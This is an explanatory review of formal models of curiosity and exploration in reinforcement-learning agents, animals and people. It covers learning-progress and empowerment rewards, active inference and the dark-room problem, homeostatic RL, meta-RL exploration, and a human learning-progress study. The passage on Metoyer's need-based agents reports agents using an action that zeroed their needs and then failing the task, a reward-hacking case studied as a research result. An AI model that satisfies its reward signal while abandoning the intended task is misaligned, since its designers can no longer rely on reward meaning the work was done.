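The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two of the basic formulas in 1991. Both assume that the agent has a world model, a program that predicts what the agent will observe next. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the prediction-error reward as:

rₜ = e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ) = ‖θₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, sₜ is the agent's situation, aₜ is its action and sₜ₊₁ is the next situation. The world model at that step is θₜ, and θₜ(sₜ, aₜ) is its prediction. The double bars denote the distance between prediction and outcome, so e is the size of the error, and the agent gets the most reward where its predictions are worst.

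The learning-progress reward is:

rₜ = e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ) − e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ₊₁)

The new symbol, θₜ₊₁, is the world model after it has trained on what just happened. If training cuts the error from 5 to 3, the agent's reward is 5 under prediction error and 2 under learning progress. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes this change in reward as a shift from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

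Designers can also reward progress in skills. Lintunen and colleagues describe a system called CURIOUS, in which a robotic arm handles cubes and the agent sets its own goals. It chooses among N kinds of goal with these probabilities:

pᵢ = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LPᵢ| / Σⱼ|LPⱼ|

LPᵢ is the rate at which the agent's success at goals of kind i is changing, and the sum runs over all the kinds. The bars around LPᵢ give its absolute value, so the agent also returns to skills it is losing. The number ε, between 0 and 1, ensures that the agent occasionally tries every kind. If the agent always succeeds at reaching for a cube, never succeeds at stacking, and has gone from 40% to 60% at pushing, it will mostly practise pushing. Bickhard's theory likewise predicts that a child will prefer drum rhythms she is still mastering.

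### A screen full of static

If each of a screen's 200 pixels turns black (0) or white (1) at random every time the agent looks, the best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel. That prediction is always off by 0.5 per pixel, so the total error is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the model trains.

An agent rewarded for prediction error receives about 7.07 each time it looks at this screen of static. Its reward for looking at anything learnable shrinks as its model improves, so it ends up watching the static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Under the learning-progress reward, an agent with a fully trained model receives 7.07 − 7.07 = 0 from the static, so it has no reason to keep watching.

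Bhaskara and Wang tested this in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half showed the same 200-pixel picture on every visit, while cells in the other half showed fresh static each time. The agents started at the edge of the static and took 35,000 steps. The table gives the final error on the learnable pictures, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
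| Visiting rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Learning progress over one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error abandoned the learnable half within a few thousand steps. Its final error was about the same as if it had guessed 0.5 for every pixel. The agent rewarded for learning progress escaped the static but still did worse than one that moved at random. Random movement works well here because no obstacles keep the agent out of the learnable half. The one-step measure of progress is also unreliable because it is computed on the picture the model has just trained on, and a little training usually improves the fit even to a random picture.

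In their own method, Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate how much error will remain when learning is complete, and subtract that estimate from the current error. The older formulas are special cases in which the estimate is fixed by a simple rule. Prediction error sets it to zero, and one-step learning progress sets it to the error left after one training step. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also uses a second model, which tracks how the error is changing.

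*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) treats learning progress as an abstract target and all these formulas as proxies for it. The poor result for one formula therefore doesn't refute the idea that animals seek learning progress. But a theory that says they do has to specify how they measure progress, and over what period.

In all these systems, the designer chooses the motive. The designer may do so because an accurate world model helps with later tasks, but the agent would pursue the reward even if the model were never useful. Amayuelas and colleagues, who write about agents built on language models, call a system "curious" only if it chooses actions by how much it expects its predictions to improve. By that criterion, an otter that merely moved away from banks it had mastered would not be curious, however much it explored.

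### Empowerment

Competence is partly a matter of control, which none of these rewards measures directly. Empowerment is the influence that an agent's actions can have on what it later senses:

𝓔(s) = max I(A; O | s), where I(A; O | s) = H(O | s) − H(O | A, s)

Here s is the current situation, A is the action and O is the later observation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For example, four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. H(O | s) is the uncertainty about the observation before the action is known, and H(O | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, I, is the mutual information. "Max" means the highest mutual information the agent could reach by changing how often it picks each action, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does.

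Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that can move up, down, left or right on a grid. In the middle, the four moves lead to four different cells, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so there are only three distinct outcomes, or about 1.58 bits. An agent seeking empowerment would therefore leave the corner. In front of the static it has no empowerment, because knowing its action doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the next picture.

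The number of steps considered together affects how much information an agent's actions carry about the outcome. Suppose a light comes on only if two successive choices of button differ. If the agent chooses at random, neither press alone carries any information about the light, but the two together determine it completely and so carry 1 bit.

Unlike learning progress, empowerment does not fade as the agent learns. Belikov points out that an agent may "camp" on a toy, such as a switch with many settings, because its effects remain varied and predictable. An agent with a notebook might fill it with random symbols, since each symbol is a lasting trace of a choice. This resembles a toddler's pleasure in making things happen, except that a toddler eventually gets bored.

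Belikov proposes to make camping unsustainable by giving the agent a limited store of energy. When energy runs low, the agent's movements become erratic, so its actions have less predictable effects and its empowerment falls. An agent that looks far enough ahead should therefore recharge, even though it is never rewarded for having energy. So far this is only a proposed experiment. If it worked, the designer would still have to stipulate the desire for control, but the search for energy would follow from it. Bickhard attempts the reverse, deriving the striving for competence from self-maintenance.

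### The free-energy principle and the dark room

The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, is meant to follow from the fact that living things persist. A living thing survives only while it stays within a narrow range of states. A human body, for example, has to stay near 37°C. The theory defines the surprise of an observation o as −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability of o for that kind of creature. An improbable observation therefore has high surprise, whether or not the creature feels surprised. To persist, a creature must keep its surprise low over time.

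Surprise is hard to calculate, because the same observation can have many hidden causes. The theory therefore holds that organisms minimise a substitute, variational free energy:

F = −ln p(o) + D[Q(x | o) ‖ p(x | o)]

Here x is the hidden state of the world, Q(x | o) is the creature's estimate of it after the observation o, and p(x | o) is the correct estimate. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative, and is zero when they match, so F is never lower than the surprise. The creature can reduce F by improving its estimate or by acting to change what it observes.

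This leads to the dark-room problem. Nothing unexpected happens in an empty dark room, so a creature that minimises surprise should apparently go in and stay there. *The feeling of grip* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2017) reports the standard reply, which Friston and colleagues gave in 2012, that animals expect to be warm and well fed. After a while in the room they would be dehydrated and short of blood sugar, which is highly surprising in the theory's sense.

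Kiverstein and colleagues think the reply is correct but incomplete, because it explains why the animal leaves to eat but not why it goes on to play. A dark room with a full larder would satisfy every expectation in the reply. Those expectations also act as set points, so the theory so far explains bodily needs much as Bickhard does, but in terms of probability.

A further reply changes what the agent minimises. In active inference, the free-energy theory of action, an agent compares policies, meaning possible sequences of actions, by their expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, examine this formula, which for a single future moment is:

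G(π) = −E[ln p*(o)] − E[D(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

Here π is the policy, and E is an average over what the agent predicts will happen if it follows π. The distribution p*(o) gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers, so the preference term, −E[ln p*(o)], is low for policies that lead to them. Q(x | π) is the agent's belief about the world before the new observation, and Q(x | o) is its belief afterwards. The average distance between them is the expected information gain. G subtracts this gain, so an agent that minimises G favours policies it expects to be informative.

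Suppose a well-fed animal can stay in a familiar dark room or enter a new room where one of two boxes holds a toy. The preference term is 1.0 for the dark room and 1.4 for the new room, because the new room is slightly colder. The animal would learn nothing by staying. In the new room, opening a box would show which one holds the toy. Both are equally likely, so the information gain is ln 2, or about 0.7. Subtracting the information gain from the preference term gives a G of 1.0 for staying and 0.7 for going, so the animal goes, because that option has the lower G.

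With this objective, the agent can leave the dark room even when it isn't hungry. But it may still seek out noise. Belikov notes that each throw of a fair die yields an information gain of ln 6 about which face is up, so an agent might go on throwing it for ever. Some versions of expected free energy add a term for what the agent learns about how the world works, and an agent that already knows the die is fair learns nothing more of this kind by throwing it. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) keeps only this added term as a curiosity reward and leaves out preferences, so an agent built that way could explore until it starved.

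### Does persistence require the information term?

Defenders of active inference argue that curiosity follows from the theory. If creatures persist by minimising free energy, they say, a creature can only consistently expect itself to choose policies that will minimise free energy in future. Because it does not yet know what it will observe, it has to average over the observations it might make. Defenders count it as an advantage that they do not have to add a bonus for curiosity, as other modellers do.

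Millidge and colleagues object that averaging free energy over the future produces a different formula. They call it the free energy of the future, or FEF:

FEF(π) = E[ln Q(x | o) − ln p*(o, x)]

G(π) = E[ln Q(x | π) − ln p*(o, x)]

Here p*(o, x) is the agent's model of the future with its preferences built in. The only difference between the formulas is that G uses the agent's belief before the observation and FEF uses its belief afterwards. Replacing the later belief with the earlier one is equivalent to subtracting the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term in G is "present by construction".

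They also argue that an agent minimising FEF would explore as little as possible, because in one way of splitting the formula, information gain increases FEF. This conclusion depends on the split. Under the approximation that gives G its two terms, everything in FEF cancels except the preference term, so the agent is indifferent to information. On either reading, a well-supplied agent has no reason to leave the dark room.

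Friston had already derived expected free energy in a different way. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) starts from systems that settle into a steady pattern of states and derives expected free energy as an upper limit on the surprise of the system's own states. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) works with whole paths through time and again arrives at an expected cost and an expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues think the steady-state approach only replaces one question with another, because the quantity from which it derives expected free energy must still be justified.

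A candle flame persists for hours without gathering information, so persistence alone cannot explain information seeking. Defenders can answer that expected free energy applies only to systems that plan, but then the information term depends on planning as well as persistence. Planners also have a practical reason to seek information, because it helps them get food and avoid danger. That reason doesn't apply to useless information, which expected free energy also rewards, so the information term comes from the choice of objective.

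Millidge and colleagues propose their own objective, the distance between the future an agent predicts and the future it prefers. This objective contains the same information term. It reduces to ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived, so one quantity can guide both perception and planning. They suggest that the free-energy principle might therefore require it.

But this objective also includes a built-in preference for variety. Suppose a man's preferences give tea a probability of 0.7 and coffee 0.3. He would drink tea every morning if he sought what he preferred, but to match his preferences as a distribution he has to drink coffee on three mornings in ten. He could live equally long either way, so persistence does not favour one objective over the other. The matching objective also rewards unpredictable observations, which could make static attractive again.

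### Variety under constraints

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that empowerment, active inference and a third theory, maximum occupancy, all describe an agent that keeps something as varied as possible while meeting a constraint. Under empowerment, the agent varies what it observes, but only as far as its actions control the result. Under active inference, it keeps its options open within limits set by its preferences, or more generally by its model of the world.

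Maximum occupancy appears to have no constraint. The agent maximises:

V(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (αH(A | sₜ) + βH(S′ | sₜ, aₜ))]

V(s) is the value of starting in situation s, and the sum runs over future steps. H(A | sₜ) is the variety of the agent's actions at step t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the variety of situations that may follow an action. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The formula includes no reward for food or safety. The agent eats because it has to survive to keep doing many different things.

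Kiefer finds a hidden constraint in how modellers represent death. In the experiments, a dead agent stays in a state where nothing varies again, so an agent that values variety avoids dying. But when a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and its matter disperses, which increases entropy. Death should therefore attract an agent that values entropy alone. The simulated agent avoids it because the modeller has separated the agent from its environment and counts only variety that a living agent can produce. The theory therefore assumes from the start that the agent should continue to exist, although it seemed to derive survival from exploration.

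Kiefer concludes that exploration is at least as fundamental to agency as the pursuit of useful outcomes, and connects this with the universe's tendency towards higher entropy. That connection is weak support for curiosity, since a candle flame increases entropy without exploring. The shared form also hides differences between the motives. For example, an astronomer can learn a great deal about distant stars without influencing them. The theorist still has to choose what the agent should vary and under what constraint, and those choices determine whether the agent seeks information, as the astronomer does, or influence, as someone playing with a switch does.

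### How fast the error falls

Kiverstein and colleagues accept the use of expected free energy but think it doesn't explain why exploring feels good. They propose that agents feel good when their errors fall faster than they have learned to expect, and bad when errors fall more slowly. For example, someone is pleased to find a conversation in a second language unexpectedly easy, while someone newly on crutches is frustrated that every trip takes so long. Even a large error can be welcome if it is part of a rapid improvement.

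These feelings also affect what people do next. Kiverstein and colleagues imagine a beginner who joins a swimming class where nearly everyone else can already do the breaststroke. Every exercise is too hard, and the beginner isn't improving. The bad feeling lowers the beginner's confidence in the current plan and makes an easier class more appealing.

The error-rate account is close to Bickhard's view that emotion is positive when an animal expects to resolve its uncertainty. Both accounts favour activities that are neither mastered nor hopeless, but they differ about steady progress. A student who is improving at exactly the usual rate and is confident of mastering the subject should feel good on Bickhard's account, but roughly neutral on the error-rate account, because progress is no faster than expected.

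Kiverstein and colleagues add that merely recognising an opportunity to reduce error faster than expected can feel good. This makes sense if "expected" refers to the person's usual rate in the past, since nobody can expect to do better than they currently expect. On that reading, a student can look forward to an unusually good lesson, and the two accounts become more similar.

The error-rate account also suggests why an otter might leave a bank it has mastered. If the otter is used to making progress, it should feel bad when its errors stop falling at the usual rate. Bickhard's premises don't imply this discomfort. But if the otter stays among familiar banks for long enough, its expectations should adjust and its boredom should then fade.

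Kiverstein and colleagues connect their proposal with robots rewarded for learning progress, and the proposal makes a similar assumption. They argue that an agent that reduces its errors faster will do better in the long run. This may explain why natural selection would make rapid progress pleasant, but the pleasure then serves as an information reward.

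## Exploration in agents that pursue only bodily needs or reward

If exploration needs no reward of its own, it should appear in agents that have no such reward. Researchers have built agents rewarded only for meeting bodily needs or for completing an ordinary task, such as reaching a goal. These models come closest to testing whether exploration can arise from pursuing other rewards.

### Reward as the relief of a need

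Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives a mathematical form to Hull's old idea that animals repeat whatever reduces a drive. The agent has internal variables, such as energy and temperature, and each has a set point. Drive is the distance from the set points, and reward is the fall in drive. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, write drive as:

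d(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ᵐ)^(1/r)

Here H is the agent's internal state, hᵢ is the current level of one variable and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers m and r control how steeply drive rises with distance from the set points.

With one variable, m = 2 and r = 1, drive is the squared distance from the set point. If the set point is 10, drive is 16 at a level of 6, 4 at 8, and 0 at 10. Food that takes the agent from 6 to 8 gives a reward of 16 − 4 = 12. The same amount gives only 4 when it takes the agent from 8 to 10. A third portion would take the agent to 12 and give a reward of −4.

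An agent that goes from 6 to 10 earns a total reward of 16, whether it eats one large meal or several small ones. It has a reason to prefer one route to another only if it discounts later rewards, meaning it counts them for less. With discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps deviations smallest over time. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that hears a bell before it gets cold. It learns to shiver at the bell, warming itself in advance to offset the cold. Other simulated agents learn to move their whole bodies because they cannot otherwise reach food.

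An agent searching for food will cover some new ground, but the squared-distance drive also gives it reasons to stay where it is. At the set point, it has no drive left to reduce. Below the set point, it avoids risk. For example, if the set point is 10 and the agent's level is 6, a certain 2 units of food bring a reward of 12. A gamble with equal odds of nothing or 4 units supplies the same amount of food on average, but it brings a reward of either 0 or 16, which averages only 8. An unfamiliar source of food is often a gamble of this kind.

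Modellers have often added exploration separately. Yoshida and colleagues say that rewards for novelty or prediction error complement homeostatic rewards and can improve exploration. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), which compares artificial agents with zebrafish, the "homeostatic" agent is penalised for acting and becomes passive. This is a very limited version of homeostasis, since the agent can save energy but has no food to find.

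*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) describes an agent with a curiosity signal that has its own set point. The signal falls once the agent has learned how a region works, so the agent can move on. The signal kept the agent exploring in a maze with few rewards. But although this need for curiosity is modelled on hunger, it is still a curiosity drive, so the agent does not pursue only bodily needs or reward.

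In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) also treated exploration as a need. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Each had needs to explore, to grasp things and to open doors, and the need to explore fell whenever the agent saw a view it had not yet seen in that episode.

For a fairer test of the need to explore, Metoyer also trained agents that had no other need. They learned the task in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster. Agents with an ordinary reward for rarely seen views learned it in 17 of 20. Metoyer concluded that the earlier success of the three-need agents had come mainly from the rewards for handling the key and the door.

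Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, object that researchers usually write motives such as "novelty is good" into their agents. They propose that curiosity could instead emerge in a "mortal agent" whose only rewards are homeostatic and whose network has memory. The network would receive what the agent senses of the outside world, what its body is doing and how its internal state is changing. They report no experiments, but there is good reason to think memory matters.

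### When trying the unknown pays

Suppose an animal knows a patch of berries that gives 1 unit of food per visit. A nearby patch that it has never tried is equally likely to always give nothing or always give 1.8 units. If the animal will eat only once, it does better at the known patch, because the unknown one gives 0.9 units on average.

Over ten visits, the animal does better on average if it tries the unknown patch first. If the patch is good, the animal stays there and gets 18 units. If it is bad, the animal gets nothing on the first visit, returns to the known patch and gets 9. The average is 13.5 units, compared with 10 for an animal that never tries the unknown patch. Even with only two visits, exploring gives a higher average, 2.3 units compared with 2.

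The animal gets no reward for information here. Trying the patch gives it slightly less food on average at first, but more later because it can act on what it found. The gain disappears if the animal cannot remember the result, because each visit is then like the only one. It also disappears if the patch changes at random between visits. The animal must also give later meals enough weight. In an endless series of visits, exploring is worthwhile only if each meal counts for more than a fifth as much as the one before it.

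This example assumes that more food is always better, which is false for a homeostatic need. Suppose an agent has a set point of 10 and starts every visit at 9. The known patch takes it to exactly 10, for a reward of 1. Even if the unknown patch is good, it takes the agent to 10.8, where the drive is 0.64, so the reward is only 0.36. This agent has no reason to try the unknown patch, however many visits remain.

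The agent would have a reason to explore if the known patch might fail one day, because it would then need another source of food. Under the squared-distance drive, a wasted trip loses less reward when the agent is nearly full. An agent at 9 misses the reward of 1 that it could have earned at the known patch. An agent at 6 misses a reward of 7, because the known patch would have raised its level to 7 and cut its drive from 16 to 9. A homeostatic agent that looks far enough ahead should therefore explore when it is nearly full, as Montgomery's well-fed rats did. But it should ignore any place that could never affect its needs.

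### Training an agent only to exploit

Animals presumably do not calculate averages, but an agent could learn to explore by experiencing many situations like this one. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related environments and so learns how to adapt to new ones. Rentschler and Roberts (2025) used this method in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* to test whether an agent trained only to maximise reward would explore.

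They compare the agent to a child playing hide-and-seek, who checks unfamiliar hiding places because knowing them will help her win later rounds. They proposed that exploration would emerge under three conditions:

- **Recurring structure:** the environment stays the same for long enough that early discoveries remain useful.
- **Memory:** the agent can use what happened in earlier episodes.
- **Long-horizon credit assignment:** learning connects an action to rewards that come much later.

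One test was a three-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chose among three options that paid out with different unknown probabilities. The other was Frozen Lake, in which the agent had to cross a grid with holes to reach a goal. Reaching the goal in t steps earned a reward of 1/t, so faster routes earned more. After each episode, a new bandit or grid replaced the old one with probability 1/n, so each lasted n episodes on average.

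Rentschler and Roberts built the agent by further training a version of the language model Llama 3.2 to estimate the value of each action. The size of its memory was the number of tokens it could take in, the small units that encode its past actions, observations and rewards. On their scale, 0 is the average score of random choices and 1 is the score of an oracle that already knows the best action.

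| Average episodes per environment | Memory in tokens | Bandit score | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 30 | 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

With both conditions in place, the agent did better on the bandit than Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.614. The agent's scores fell to about zero when the environment changed after every episode or when its memory was too short. It needed a longer memory on the grid because each episode took more steps. On the bandit, 256 tokens of memory worked slightly better than 1,024, which suggests that the agent needs a minimum amount of memory but doesn't always benefit from more.

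In the grid, the agents tended to search outwards from the start and later kept to routes that led to the goal. But in some runs they never found the goal, and in others they found it early by luck and stopped exploring. They also wasted many steps walking into walls.

Rentschler and Roberts then removed the long horizon, so that training credited an action only with rewards from the current episode. They had expected exploration to disappear. The score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 on the grid but hardly changed on the bandit.

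Their explanation relies on Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of estimates for each option, draws one at random from each range, and chooses the option with the highest draw. In the patch example, it would draw 1.8 for the unknown patch half the time and go there, without considering any later visit. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that their language model does something similar, because its value estimates vary irregularly with the details of its history. As they would expect, the agent's choices varied a lot at first and became more regular as it gained experience. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling and acknowledge that they have no theoretical account of it.

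This kind of exploration does not fit their own definition, which requires an agent to choose actions in order to get information. It is more like the otter that drifts to a new bank without preferring it.

When the bandit changes after every episode, no strategy can do better than chance on average, and Thompson sampling also scored about zero. Exploring could no longer help the agent, so its low scores do not show that it had stopped exploring.

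The agent also did not have to discover through its own choices that unfamiliar actions can bring reward. It learned from records of uniformly random actions, and its memory was filled with more random experience before each test. Its original training on human text may have given it some useful search patterns too, though the experiments do not test this.

### When training discourages exploration

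An agent that learns from its own choices can learn to avoid exploring. Suppose the animal with two patches tries the unknown one first but has not learned to act on the result, so it chooses between the patches at random on its nine later visits. It gets 9.45 units on average, less than the 10 it would get by never exploring. If it learns from total reward at this stage, it will learn not to explore, so it will never learn to use what exploring reveals.

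*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) found this trap in several leading methods. In its simplest test, one arm of a bandit always gave a reward of 0.5, while the others gave 0 on average, though some gave much more. RL², which trains one agent to maximise its total reward, learned to take only the guaranteed 0.5 in four of five training runs. Those agents collected exactly 50 over 100 choices, while Thompson sampling averaged 123.3. RL² explored well when the guaranteed arm gave 0, because exploring then didn't reduce expected reward.

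The same thing happened in more complex tests. In dark rooms where most of the hidden objects carried a penalty, agents trained with RL² rarely moved. In a maze with similar risks, agents trained with two of the three standard methods only turned in place.

Rentschler and Roberts's agents probably avoided this trap because their bandit had no safe arm and because random actions kept providing information about every arm, whichever one the agent preferred. Whether a reward-seeking agent explores therefore depends on how it learns as well as on its objective.

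Norman and Clune's solution is to train one policy to explore and another to exploit, then combine them. The exploring policy is rewarded when the information it gathers helps the exploiting policy do better. The combined agent averaged 127.7 on the bandit. But Norman and Clune had separated exploration from the pursuit of reward and given it its own incentive, which is in effect a reward for useful information only.

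### Selection among reward functions

Evolution could have solved the problem by making exploration rewarding. Belikov notes that nature does not give organisms a reward function, so evolution must have produced their preferences. Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by searching for the reward function that makes a learning agent fittest. They measured fitness as the amount of food the agent eats over its lifetime. The agent learns from whatever reward function the search gives it, which need not involve food.

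Singh and colleagues put an agent in a grid with two boxes. A closed box could contain food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate at the next step. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. Of the 54,000 reward functions compared, the best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening boxes was attractive in itself. The agent "played" with the boxes while they were empty, and knew how to reach and open them when the food arrived.

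In the foraging experiment, a worm was at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent could not see it from a distance. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The agent's reward combined eating with a term for doing something it had not done recently:

1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The term is 0 if the agent repeats the action immediately and 0.9 if it repeats it after ten steps.

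The best reward function gave this term a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. Taking an action for the first time in ten steps therefore earned about six times as much reward as eating a worm. The table gives the average number of worms agents ate in a lifetime of 10,000 steps.

| What the agent's reward depended on | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (random behaviour) | 60.5 |
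| Eating and actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating got stuck, because it expected to find worms where it had found them before and could not remember which corridors it had just checked. The reward for actions it had taken less recently made the agent search all the corridors in turn. Singh and colleagues conclude that rewards of this kind compensate for an agent's limitations. They cite an argument by two economists that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do best with the single goal of having as many descendants as possible.

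The conclusion fits the patch example well, because the foraging agent lacked the memory that makes exploration useful without a built-in reward for information. Such a reward can also keep an inexperienced agent exploring until exploration starts to help it. It would therefore be most useful to young animals and to those with poor memories or short lives. Selection would favour it less in animals that remember well and plan ahead.

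The experiment does not show how a taste for novelty could first arise. Singh and colleagues added the term for less recent actions because they expected it to help, and the search determined only its weight. They also included every reward function based on food alone, so the best function could not do worse than those, but it gave surprisingly little weight to food. Later researchers have looked for faster ways to find good rewards, and *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) describes several, including one that adjusts the reward step by step while the agent learns.

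An information reward is built in even if it evolved, so exploration that depends on it is not derived. But evolution and learning can both shape exploration. For example, selection might give newborn animals a reward for novelty, and experience might then teach them which kinds of exploration help them eat.

### Needs written in code

An agent can provide evidence about exploration even if it follows only its designer's norms. But if Bickhard is right that self-maintenance grounds norms, whether these agents have norms of their own depends on whether they maintain themselves.

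Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, takes up Man and Damasio's question about artificial agents, "Whose goals?" Sims imagines a machine that recognises threatening dogs correctly 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one. Its accuracy matters to its designers but doesn't affect its own survival. Sims argues that a living system's basic task is to keep itself going, and calls its tendency to bring about states that allow this "self-concern". Simulated evolution does not automatically produce self-concern, because designers choose the settings and decide what counts as fitness. Singh and colleagues, for example, measured fitness by counting worms.

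A homeostatic agent's rewards come from its own needs, but a programmer can change the set point for a need from 10 to 50. If the simulated world contains enough food, the agent may regulate itself around 50 just as well. A mouse doesn't choose its set points either, but its body limits which ones will keep it alive, and it would die if its body temperature settled at 50°C.

Modellers can build in limits of this kind. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that a homeostatic agent's settings are not arbitrary, because its viability depends on them. It describes the agent's body as "vulnerable", meaning that the agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. For example, low energy might slow an agent down and make food harder to reach. In Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell, the designers wrote the reactions that produce the limit of survival but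 did not choose the limit directly.

Metoyer's experiments illustrate that a coded need can be only loosely connected to what it stands for. Some agents had an extra action that set all their needs to zero. These agents learned to get through the door to the goal in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the action. The best strategy for earning reward was to use the action once or twice and still reach the goal, but the agents kept acting almost at random while their needs stayed low. An animal could also lose its hunger without eating, for instance by taking a drug, but it would still starve.

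Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, points out that a modeller can treat hunger as part of the agent or as part of its environment by moving the boundary between them. The mathematics works either way, so placing a need inside the agent does not establish that the need is the agent's own.

By Bickhard's account, the test of whether an agent maintains itself is whether its activity helps to maintain the physical process it consists of. A simulated agent fails this test. When its energy reaches zero, the program typically ends the episode and starts another, and the computer receives electricity whether the agent eats or starves. The agent could be said to maintain itself within its simulated world, but only in the sense that a simulated candle burns without using up any wax.

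A robot that recharges its own battery is a harder case. Yoshida and colleagues report that homeostatic reinforcement learning has worked on real robots, and a robot of this kind could stop what it was doing and return to its charger whenever its battery ran low. It would then be changing its activity to keep that activity going, which is close to what Bickhard means by recursive self-maintenance. But if it failed, its body would stay intact and someone could switch it on again a year later, whereas a starved animal cannot be restarted. So the robot's activity depends on what it does, but its body mostly does not. Still, the robot has at least one standard that nobody chose for it, because an engineer can decide how low the battery gets before the robot turns back, but not how much charge it needs to reach the charger.

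## What people and animals explore when no need is pressing

Researchers have to infer an infant's or a monkey's goals from what it looks at, chooses or gives up, whereas an engineer can find an artificial agent's goals in its code. Such behaviour can help to decide between four explanations of curiosity. Bickhard ties exploration to a learned expectation of resolving uncertainty. On the learning-progress account, people and animals explore where their errors are decreasing. On an instrumental account, they seek information only for what they can do with it. The fourth explanation is that evolution made novelty or information attractive in itself.

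Many findings fit all four explanations, but they disagree about some cases:

| Case | Expected resolution (Bickhard) | Learning progress | Usefulness | Evolved drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A task nobody can learn | Loses its appeal once people stop expecting to work it out | Loses its appeal once errors stop falling | Appeals only if trying it pays | May keep its appeal |
| Early news of a reward the animal cannot affect | Appeals, because it ends the uncertainty | Has little appeal, because there is nothing to get better at | Has no appeal | Appeals |
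| A new object, soon after birth | Has little appeal until the infant learns that such uncertainty resolves | Appeals once the infant starts to improve | Has little appeal until the infant learns that exploring pays | Appeals |
| Strong hunger or pain | Stops exploration | No clear prediction | Limits exploration to the search for relief | Competes with the drive |

The last column is the least firm, because a drive could be towards novelty, surprise or answers, and each would produce different behaviour.

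### Choosing among tasks

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 adults played an online guessing game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature, such as the size of a monster's flame, determined the answer. The second family also had an irrelevant feature, and the third required players to combine two features. In the fourth, the food each monster liked was random, so there was nothing to learn.

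After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns to use as they liked. The researchers asked 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the other 186 no goal. The groups divided their free turns as follows:

| Monster family | No goal | Preparing for a test |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| One feature plus an irrelevant one | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Two features combined | 22.2% | 23.2% |
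| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

On average, players without a goal spent the most time on the easiest family, and players preparing for a test spent the most on the one they could not learn, so neither group concentrated on what was difficult but learnable. The first result fits poorly with both Bickhard's account and the learning-progress account, since players soon have nothing left to learn from an easy family. But each player earned a flat $1 for up to an hour's work, so some may have wanted an easy time. Individual players also differed greatly from the average. Of the 186 players who were not told to learn, 52 mastered all three learnable families, and these players favoured the two hardest families.

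To find out what guided each player, Ten and colleagues fitted a formula to the choices:

U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP

U is how attractive a family is to the player. PC is the number of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family, and LP is the change in success between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how strongly PC and LP affect the player's choices. Even after a penalty for the extra term, the full formula fitted better than either term alone for 74% of the players without a goal and 71% of those with one.

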